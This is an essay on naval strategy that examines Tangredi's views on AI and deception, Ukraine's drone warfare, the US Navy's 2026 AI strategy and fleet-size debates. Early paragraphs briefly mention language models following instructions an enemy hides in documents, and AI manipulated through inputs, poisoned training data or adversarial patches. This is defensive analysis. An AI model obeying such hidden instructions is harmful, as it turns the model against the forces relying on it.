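Tangredi's account of AI is now a poor guide to what large language models can do. He described AI as statistical methods that compare new information with training data until they find an approximate fit, and credited it with simulating two human attributes, speech and visual recognition. This is a fair description of an image classifier, and Goldman and Grossman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, still describe large language models as predictive models built from text. But these models now write software, prove theorems and find security flaws. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* mentions a Navy AI program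 that reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes.

Models that can reason could do some of what Tangredi's third question requires. One might notice that a supposed carrier had no escorts and had launched no aircraft, and recommend another look. It would have less evidence of deception if the enemy had also faked the escorts. Language models may also follow instructions an enemy has hidden in the documents or messages they read, a weakness Tangredi did not discuss in 2021.

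It is hard to know how often attacks on AI would succeed in battle. Lifeboat Foundation's *SABER Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025) reproduces a description of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By 2014, researchers had shown that they could manipulate an AI system if they controlled its input. Later work confirmed the risk from corrupted training data and physical patches that help an object evade recognition. But researchers have usually tested such attacks under tightly controlled conditions, unlike those on a battlefield.

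Goldman, a strategist at the National Security Agency, and Grossman, a data scientist, agree with Tangredi that having the best algorithm does not decide the contest. They argue that a good enough model in service is more useful than a better one in a laboratory, and that the shortage of good data about warfare is a fundamental limitation. They also warn that an enemy can attack every step between collecting data and using a model, so accurate sensors would not be enough protection.

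Tangredi shows that an enemy can deceive AI, but not that a military with AI is easier to deceive than one without it. A military deciding whether to buy AI needs that comparison.

### Deception in Ukraine

Some of the most successful deception in Ukraine has targeted people. Before its 2024 offensive into Russia's Kursk region, Ukraine encouraged the Russians to believe it could not attack on a large scale. Better image recognition would not have corrected that belief. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of soldiers' voices, and ground robots then attacked where the Russians did not expect them.

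Russia sends dozens of decoy drones almost every night to overwhelm Ukraine's air defences and confuse the people directing them. Ryan and Singer expect militaries to need AI to see through such deception, because sensors will produce more data than people can search. They expect enemies to attack the AI for the same reason.

One prominent use of AI in Ukraine, the "pixel-lock" drones that Goldman and Grossman describe, doesn't require the AI to detect deception. A Ukrainian operator outside the range of Russian jamming hands control to a vision model, which tracks the target's pixels in the video and steers the drone towards them. The drone passes Tangredi's first test because its data come from its own camera. It doesn't have to pass his third because the operator has already decided that the target is real. If the operator chose a dummy tank, the drone would fly into it. In 2025 Russia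 regained an advantage by controlling its drones through fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect, so better AI was not the only way to compete.

### The Navy's 2026 strategy

In July 2026 the acting secretary of the US Navy, Hung Cao, released a seven-page strategy for data and AI. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) calls it a roadmap to an "AI-first" fleet. The strategy is built around a five-step cycle in which the Navy collects data, moves it to where computers can process it, controls access, develops models, and tests and uses the results. Lessons from the last step feed back into the first. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*, the main measure of progress is "mean time to effect", which is how quickly the Navy turns data into a result on the battlefield.

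The strategy is strongest on data availability. The Decoder reports that the strategy calls for language models and AI agents aboard warships that keep working when an enemy jams or cuts communications. MeriTalk's *Navy Strategy Outlines Roadmap to Weaponize Data, AI* reports a plan to bring operational systems and sensors into a single data network. A new AI War Council will approve wartime changes to data-sharing rules in advance, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). Its deadline is the end of December 2026.

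There is a strong case for running AI on board a destroyer, but doing so does not supply the data the AI needs. Babick points out in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* that an enemy may cut the ship's communications for long periods and that transmitting can give away its position. AI that needs a distant computer would then be useless. Even with an onboard model, a destroyer cut off from satellites would have to look for a distant enemy with its own sensors, helicopters and drones.

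It is less clear how well the Navy's systems would work with partial or false data. Babick wants maintenance software to show sailors the reason for each recommendation and its confidence level, and the same feature would help a crew judge a doubtful radar contact. The Navy's main measure could encourage errors, since a quick attack on a decoy also has a short time to effect. Navy chief technology officer Justin Fanelli told GovCIO Media & Research that the service also judges investments by cost and operational effectiveness. Those measures should reveal some of these errors if the Navy tests its systems against good decoys.

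Detecting deception is not one of the six goals in the Navy's summary, though individual weapons programmes may still require it. In its slides, the Pentagon's Office of the Assistant Secretary for Critical Technologies calls AI systems brittle and warns that enemies who use AI will keep changing their tactics during a mission, so it is aware of the kind of problem Tangredi raises.

Still, the military is under a lot of pressure to adopt AI quickly. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes a Pentagon mandate for "wartime speeds" of adoption, with a 30-day requirement for keeping up with new AI models. That leaves little time to find out how a new model handles decoys. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s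 ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

Speed could also be a defence against deception if operators can retrain an AI system quickly. In July 2026 the Navy tested an AI sonar system, Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX, in an exercise near Hawaii. Peck (2026), in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, reports that helicopters dropped floating sensors and the system helped their crews identify targets from the sounds. Lockheed said that operators on the ground retrained the models on new sounds in minutes and sent the results back over an encrypted link. If a decoy submarine fooled the system once, operators might retrain it on the decoy's sound before the next search. But if they mistook the decoy for a real submarine, the retraining would spread their mistake to the fleet just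 as fast. An enemy would also try to jam the link.

In its strategy, the Navy predicts that the force that learns faster will dominate "over a protracted conflict", but a missile battle between fleets could end much sooner. Tangredi cites the naval tactician Wayne Hughes, who called the aim of such a battle "attacking effectively first". A fleet that fired its first salvo at decoys might have too few missiles left to use what it learned.

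## Fleet size and the credibility of US naval deterrence

According to Tangredi, anti-access strategies have usually failed against a stronger maritime power. But against China the United States would have the smaller fleet, and he argued in *Bigger Fleets Win* that this should worry American leaders more than it does.

### The 28 wars

Tangredi examined 28 wars in which reputable historians judge that fighting at sea contributed substantially to the outcome. They run from the Greco-Persian Wars to the proxy conflicts of the Cold War, according to Lendon's CNN analysis, *Expert’s warning to US Navy on China*. Tangredi counts a side as the victor if it achieved the strategic objectives it fought for, and its technology as superior if a capability that only it possessed decided at least one major engagement. He reports that the side with the larger fleet won 25 of the wars, and that a smaller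 fleet with better technology won the other three.

The Byzantine Empire held off Vikings, Slavs, Turks and Arabs until about AD 1000, when the Arabs learned to make an equivalent of Greek fire, the burning liquid Byzantine ships sprayed at enemies. Portugal beat the Mamluks, the Ottomans and their allies in the Indian Ocean between 1500 and 1580. The British East India Company and several European states beat imperial China between about 1840 and 1900. Tangredi does not find these cases reassuring, presumably because the losers were well behind in naval technology and China no longer is.

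The figure of 25 is less reliable than it looks, because Tangredi also writes that when two fleets were about equal, better strategy or better crews decided the war. Some of the 25 victories must therefore have gone to a fleet that was not meaningfully larger, but his summary counts them with the rest. CSIS, a Washington research centre, repeats the figure without this qualification in *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup*.

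The Greco-Persian Wars are an awkward case because the Persians lost at Salamis even though, according to ancient writers and most modern historians, they had the larger fleet. Storms had already wrecked many Persian ships, and Tangredi makes an exception for luck, which he defines as an act of nature that cancels one side's advantages. But a rule that larger fleets always win unless they are unlucky is hard to disprove.

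The score of three in 28 also does not give the odds of victory for a smaller, better-equipped navy. Those odds depend on how many of the 28 wars involved such a navy. If only six did, the better-equipped navy won half of them. Tangredi's definition of superior technology makes these wars harder to count. He cites Napoleonic France as a navy with better-designed ships that lost to a larger one, but French ship design decided no major fleet battle against the British, so it was not superior technology by his own definition.

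He also counts periods of very different lengths as single cases. The Byzantine case covers centuries, and the Chinese one includes two Opium Wars and a war with France. Splitting them up would give technology a better record. Even the shortest of the three cases lasted about 60 years, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that technological advantages were "inevitably short-lived". The claim is more plausible when he limits it to near-peers, who can copy each other quickly.

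Japan and the United States each began the Second World War with eight aircraft carriers, and the Americans had divided theirs between two oceans. During the war Japan built 18 carriers of all kinds and the United States built 144. Tangredi presents this as a victory for numbers, which it was by 1944, but the two sides had equal numbers of carriers in December 1941, and the later US advantage came from its bigger shipyards. More generally, a rich state can afford a large fleet along with good training, distant bases and useful allies, so fleet size may partly be a proxy for wealth.

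CSIS cites a US Navy briefing slide that put China's shipbuilding capacity at 230 times that of the United States. If shipbuilding capacity decides long naval wars, China is in a stronger position than fleet size alone would suggest.

### What mass does in a battle

Tangredi's explanation of why numbers matter is more convincing than his tally of wars. He uses "mass" for the number of ships, aircraft, weapons and sensors a force can bring to a fight and replace. A fleet with enough mass can lose ships to the enemy's first salvo and still win. American planners in the Cold War expected the Soviet navy to shoot first, and they wanted 600 ships partly so that the survivors could keep fighting. A large fleet can also fire from several directions at once, faster than the enemy's defences can respond. It can watch more of the ocean, which helps with what Hughes called scouting, or finding the enemy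 and reporting it in time to act. It also has ships to replace its losses, which matters to a country whose shipyards probably could not build replacements during a war.

A large fleet would also use up the enemy's expensive precision missiles and give the enemy more targets to sort through. But Tangredi thinks a navy should not build ships just to absorb missiles, because missiles are cheaper than ships.

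Hughes put part of this into his salvo equations, which estimate what two fleets do to each other in an exchange of missiles. For each side:

ships lost = (incoming good shots − shots defeated) ÷ hits needed per ship

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet of ten ships fights a fleet of five better ships, and that any ship goes out of action after two hits. Each ship in the larger fleet fires two shots that will hit unless the defender stops them, and can stop one incoming shot. Each ship in the smaller fleet fires four such shots and can stop two. Both fleets fire 20 shots and stop ten, so each takes ten hits. That puts five ships out of action on each side, which is half of the larger fleet and all of the smaller one.

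The five ships had twice the firepower and twice the defences of their opponents, but to suffer only the same proportional losses, each would also have to survive until its fourth hit. A navy with half as many ships needs ships that are twice as good at attack, defence and taking damage.

The result changes if the five ships fire before the ten can reply. They put five of the ten out of action, and then stop all ten shots that the survivors fire. Tangredi writes that beyond some degree of imbalance the larger fleet cannot lose, even if its opponent attacks effectively first. The equations support him, but in this example a two-to-one advantage is not large enough.

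| Hypothetical exchange | Larger fleet loses | Smaller fleet loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ships against five, firing together | 5 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, but the five each take four hits | 5 of 10 | 2.5 of 5 |
| Ten against five, and the five fire first | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Fourteen against five, and the five fire first | 3 of 14 | 5 of 5 |

China is projected to have about one and a half times as many ships as the United States in 2030. At that ratio, finding the enemy first could matter more than the number of ships, which fits Tangredi's earlier advice to spend on sensors. The equations also assume that every ship is in range and that each fleet spreads its fire evenly over real targets, and neither would be true of a fleet with poor scouting.

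Tangredi goes too far when he calls attrition "the sole goal of naval warfare". He reasons that a fleet at sea has no fixed lines for an enemy to breach or go around. But a Chinese invasion force would have to reach a fixed destination, Taiwan, and the United States could defeat the invasion by sinking the transports while most Chinese warships were still afloat. CSIS describes war games in which China lost 52 major surface warships, the United States lost between 7 and 20, and China still had more of them left. Commander Collin Fox, in a letter printed in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Sea Power Dialogue*, cited recent war games as evidence that the United States could nonetheless deny China its objectives for the first four weeks, with extreme losses.

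### Counting the two navies

Tangredi warned that by the end of the decade China might have 460 ships and the United States perhaps as few as 260. He said that estimates varied, and his figures came from the alarming end of the range. The Congressional Research Service's *China Naval Modernization* (2022) quoted a Pentagon projection of 460 Chinese ships, but compared it with an American fleet of 290 or 291. In December 2022, a month before Tangredi's article appeared, the Congressional Research Service (2022) quoted a newer Pentagon projection of 440 Chinese ships. The projection quoted in its *China Naval Modernization* (2024) was 435.

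The American fleet has not shrunk as Tangredi feared. It had 291 "battle force" ships (warships and the support ships that sail with them) in 2026, according to FPRI's *The Golden Fleet on Paper* (2026). The EurAsian Times quotes a later Congressional Research Service edition that projects 294 for 2030. If China has 435 ships by then, its lead would be about 140, compared with the 200 implied by Tangredi's figures. The Pentagon's 2024 report put China's battle force at over 370 ships, as 19FortyFive notes, which is still well short of 435.

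The China specialist Erickson (2023) points out in *O’Rourke’s Latest CRS Report* that the US Navy counts Chinese ships by the same rules as its own, so the totals are comparable, but they are still a crude measure. China's lead almost disappears when CSIS counts only armed ships of more than 1,000 tonnes. The United States is far ahead by tonnage, though Ruitenberg (2026) reports in *China built more than twice naval tonnage of US in 2024-25* that China is catching up.

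| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle force in 2030, as Tangredi warned | 260 | 460 | Tangredi |
| Battle force in 2030, later projection | 294 | 435 | The EurAsian Times |
| Armed ships over 1,000 tonnes | 219 | 234 | CSIS |
| Vertical launch cells for missiles | about 9,900 | about 4,200 | CSIS |
| Nuclear submarines | 66 | 12 | CSIS |
| Tonnage of combat fleet, January 2026 | 3.11 million | 1.44 million | Ruitenberg |
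| Combat tonnage built, 2024–25 | 270,509 | 636,208 | Ruitenberg |

The gap in tonnage narrowed by about 250,000 tons in two years. At that pace, China would need about 13 more years to close it. But aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships account for about 90% of the gap, according to CSIS, and analysts disagree about how useful carriers would be against an enemy with long-range missiles.

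Launch cell counts are closer to the inputs of the salvo equations, since cells limit how many missiles a fleet can fire before it reloads. When CSIS counted, the United States had more than twice as many cells as China. CSIS thought China might overtake it by 2027 if the trend continued. That looks too fast, because China would have to more than double its total in about three years. The American fleet might therefore do better in a single exchange between whole fleets, but it would need missiles to fill its cells. Gerard Roncolato, a retired captain who wrote to the U.S. Naval Institute in support of Tangredi, worried that the first day of a war might use up a year's production of SM-6 missiles. Admiral Mike Gilday, then head of the US Navy, conceded in January 2023 that it would not match China "missile for missile".

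Fleet comparisons also leave out land-based weapons. Tangredi notes that the war would take place within range of China's air and rocket forces. In the salvo equations, a missile fired from a truck counts the same as one fired from a ship, but the Americans cannot remove the truck by sinking ships. For most of the period Tangredi studied, shore guns reached only a few miles, so his 28 wars probably understate the help China's navy would get near its own coast. The United States can also put launchers ashore if its allies agree, as it has in the Philippines.

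Another correspondent, Joe Greco, objected that Tangredi had ignored allied navies and modern communications. He has a point about the allies. By CSIS's count, Japan has 52 substantial surface ships and South Korea 30, and either navy, added to the US fleet, would eliminate China's lead in warships. But neither country has promised to fight over Taiwan, and Greco's list of partners includes Indonesia, which is not an American ally. His argument about communications is weaker. It relies on Project Overmatch, a Navy programme to connect its forces, but China would try to jam or cut those connections. Tangredi had already accepted that fleets need such networks for scouting, and he argued that a fleet with more ships and sensors benefits more from them.

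### What Tangredi asks of American leaders

Tangredi does not recommend a fleet size, leaving elected officials and the Navy to decide whether the United States should have 250 ships or 500. They can pay for a fleet that keeps up with China's or bet on better technology, in which case he wants them to publicly "identify, acknowledge, and own that risk." He thought betting on technology was unwise because he expected China to lead in military AI as well. He had discussed other ways to revamp the fleet in CIMSEC's *Force Structure Perspectives* (2020), an interview that predates the study, but he appears not to have published a target fleet size since.

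Some of Tangredi's opponents held a more nuanced view than the slogan he attacks, that "numbers don't matter". Lendon quotes a 2022 Navy plan, according to which technology, concepts and partners would decide a war "more than fleet size alone". That view is compatible with wanting more ships.

Tangredi's best reply is that nobody knows how advanced weapons will perform between equals. He cited the Dupuy Institute, which studies land warfare, as finding models of future combat difficult to validate. Christopher Lawrence, the institute's director, responded on its blog that this did not sound like his view, and that a model which cannot predict past wars is no guide to future ones. But Lawrence did recognise one remark as his own, that well-matched modern forces had not fought each other for 25 years. That gap in the evidence counts equally against confidence in technology and confidence that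 numbers would prevail.

Whether the United States can deter China from attacking Taiwan depends on how much American force China's leaders think could arrive in time, and whether they think a president would risk it. The Navy spreads its ships around the world, and Tangredi notes that regional commanders already ask for more than it can send. Roncolato adds that a fleet of a few expensive ships makes commanders cautious, because they cannot replace what they lose. A president would have the same worry about an aircraft carrier. A threat to send ships that the country cannot do without is not very credible, and this is a stronger argument for a bigger fleet than anything in the 28 wars.

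If a president told voters that the Navy might lose, Beijing would hear it too, a drawback that Tangredi does not discuss. The drawback is probably small, since China can count American ships itself. Congress is also unlikely to pay for a larger fleet if the Navy keeps insisting that the present one is enough.

### The 2026 shipbuilding plan and the battleship

In May 2026, the Navy released a 30-year shipbuilding plan called "Golden Fleet". McCormack, in *Navy releases FY27 shipbuilding plan*, reports that the battle force would grow from 288 ships in 2027 to 398 in 2056. Seapower (2026) reports an interim goal of 355 crewed ships, the number US law already requires, by 2040. China's fleet is projected to reach 435 ships a decade earlier. Seapower also notes that earlier US plans failed to meet similar goals.

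NTD's *US Navy Plans Over 450 Vessels by Early 2030s, First Nuclear-Powered Battleship* explains that the plan's "450+ vessels by the early 2030s" include auxiliaries and some uncrewed vessels alongside traditional warships, so the total is not comparable with China's 435. Totals for planned orders also depend on what is counted. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Navy Unveils $65.8 Billion Shipbuilding Push to Launch Trump’s ‘Golden Fleet’*, reports that the Navy wants 122 ships over five years, besides 63 uncrewed ones, while Janes counts 75 ships in the main shipbuilding budget for the same years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that the whole plan would cost about $54 billion a year, according to Ceder (2026) in *Navy’s 2027 shipbuilding plan would cost $54B a year, federal agency says*.

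Uncrewed vessels are the cheapest way to add mass in Tangredi's sense, which includes weapons and sensors as well as ships. Defense One (2026) reports that the Navy plans to buy 47 medium ones by 2031 and to have 72 in 2056, though the administration is still reviewing the later figures. Even if all 47 counted as full warships, the American total would be only about 340. The uncrewed vessels could carry missiles and sensors, and an enemy would have to use missiles to destroy them. They would probably be poor at defending themselves, and would be less useful if China jammed their links to the fleet.

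The most disputed part of the plan is a new class of battleship, which President Trump announced in December 2025. The Navy wants 15 of them, nuclear-powered and armed with hypersonic missiles, a rail gun and lasers. Roza (2026), in *Trump-class battleship could cost almost as much as an aircraft carrier*, reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects them to average $18.3 billion each, compared with the Navy's estimate of $10.4 billion, which left out nuclear propulsion.

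Supporters say the ships would concentrate heavy firepower and carry large stocks of missiles. CSIS's *Why the Golden Fleet Will Sail* defends the general idea of large ships that can fire massed salvos, but calls for a debate about cost and maintenance before anyone settles on a design. Tangredi counts massed fire among the advantages of large fleets, so his theory offers some support for the battleship.

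The salvo equations give more support to the battleship's critics. A modern American destroyer costs between $2.5 billion and $3 billion, so one battleship would cost about as much as six or seven destroyers. To replace six destroyers, the equations require a ship with six times the firepower, six times the defences and six times the ability to take hits. The ability to take hits is the hardest to build, because a missile that wrecks the main radar can put a big ship out of the fight just as it can a small one. According to Roza, CBO warned that concentrating firepower on a few ships contradicts the Navy's goal of spreading it over many.

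The battleships would also compete with smaller warships for shipyards. CBO's *The Navy's New Battleship Program* (2026) estimates that, compared with the 2025 plan, shipbuilders would have to produce 60% more tonnage of large surface warships and about 40% less of small ones. CSIS had recommended investing in frigates, corvettes and uncrewed vessels, which shipyards can build faster and in greater numbers.

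Goldstein (2026) writes in *Chinese military analysts can’t wait for the US Navy’s battleship era* that Chinese military analysts are already looking for the battleship's weaknesses. Even if they find few, a president would think hard before sending an $18 billion ship, one of only 15, within range of Chinese missiles.
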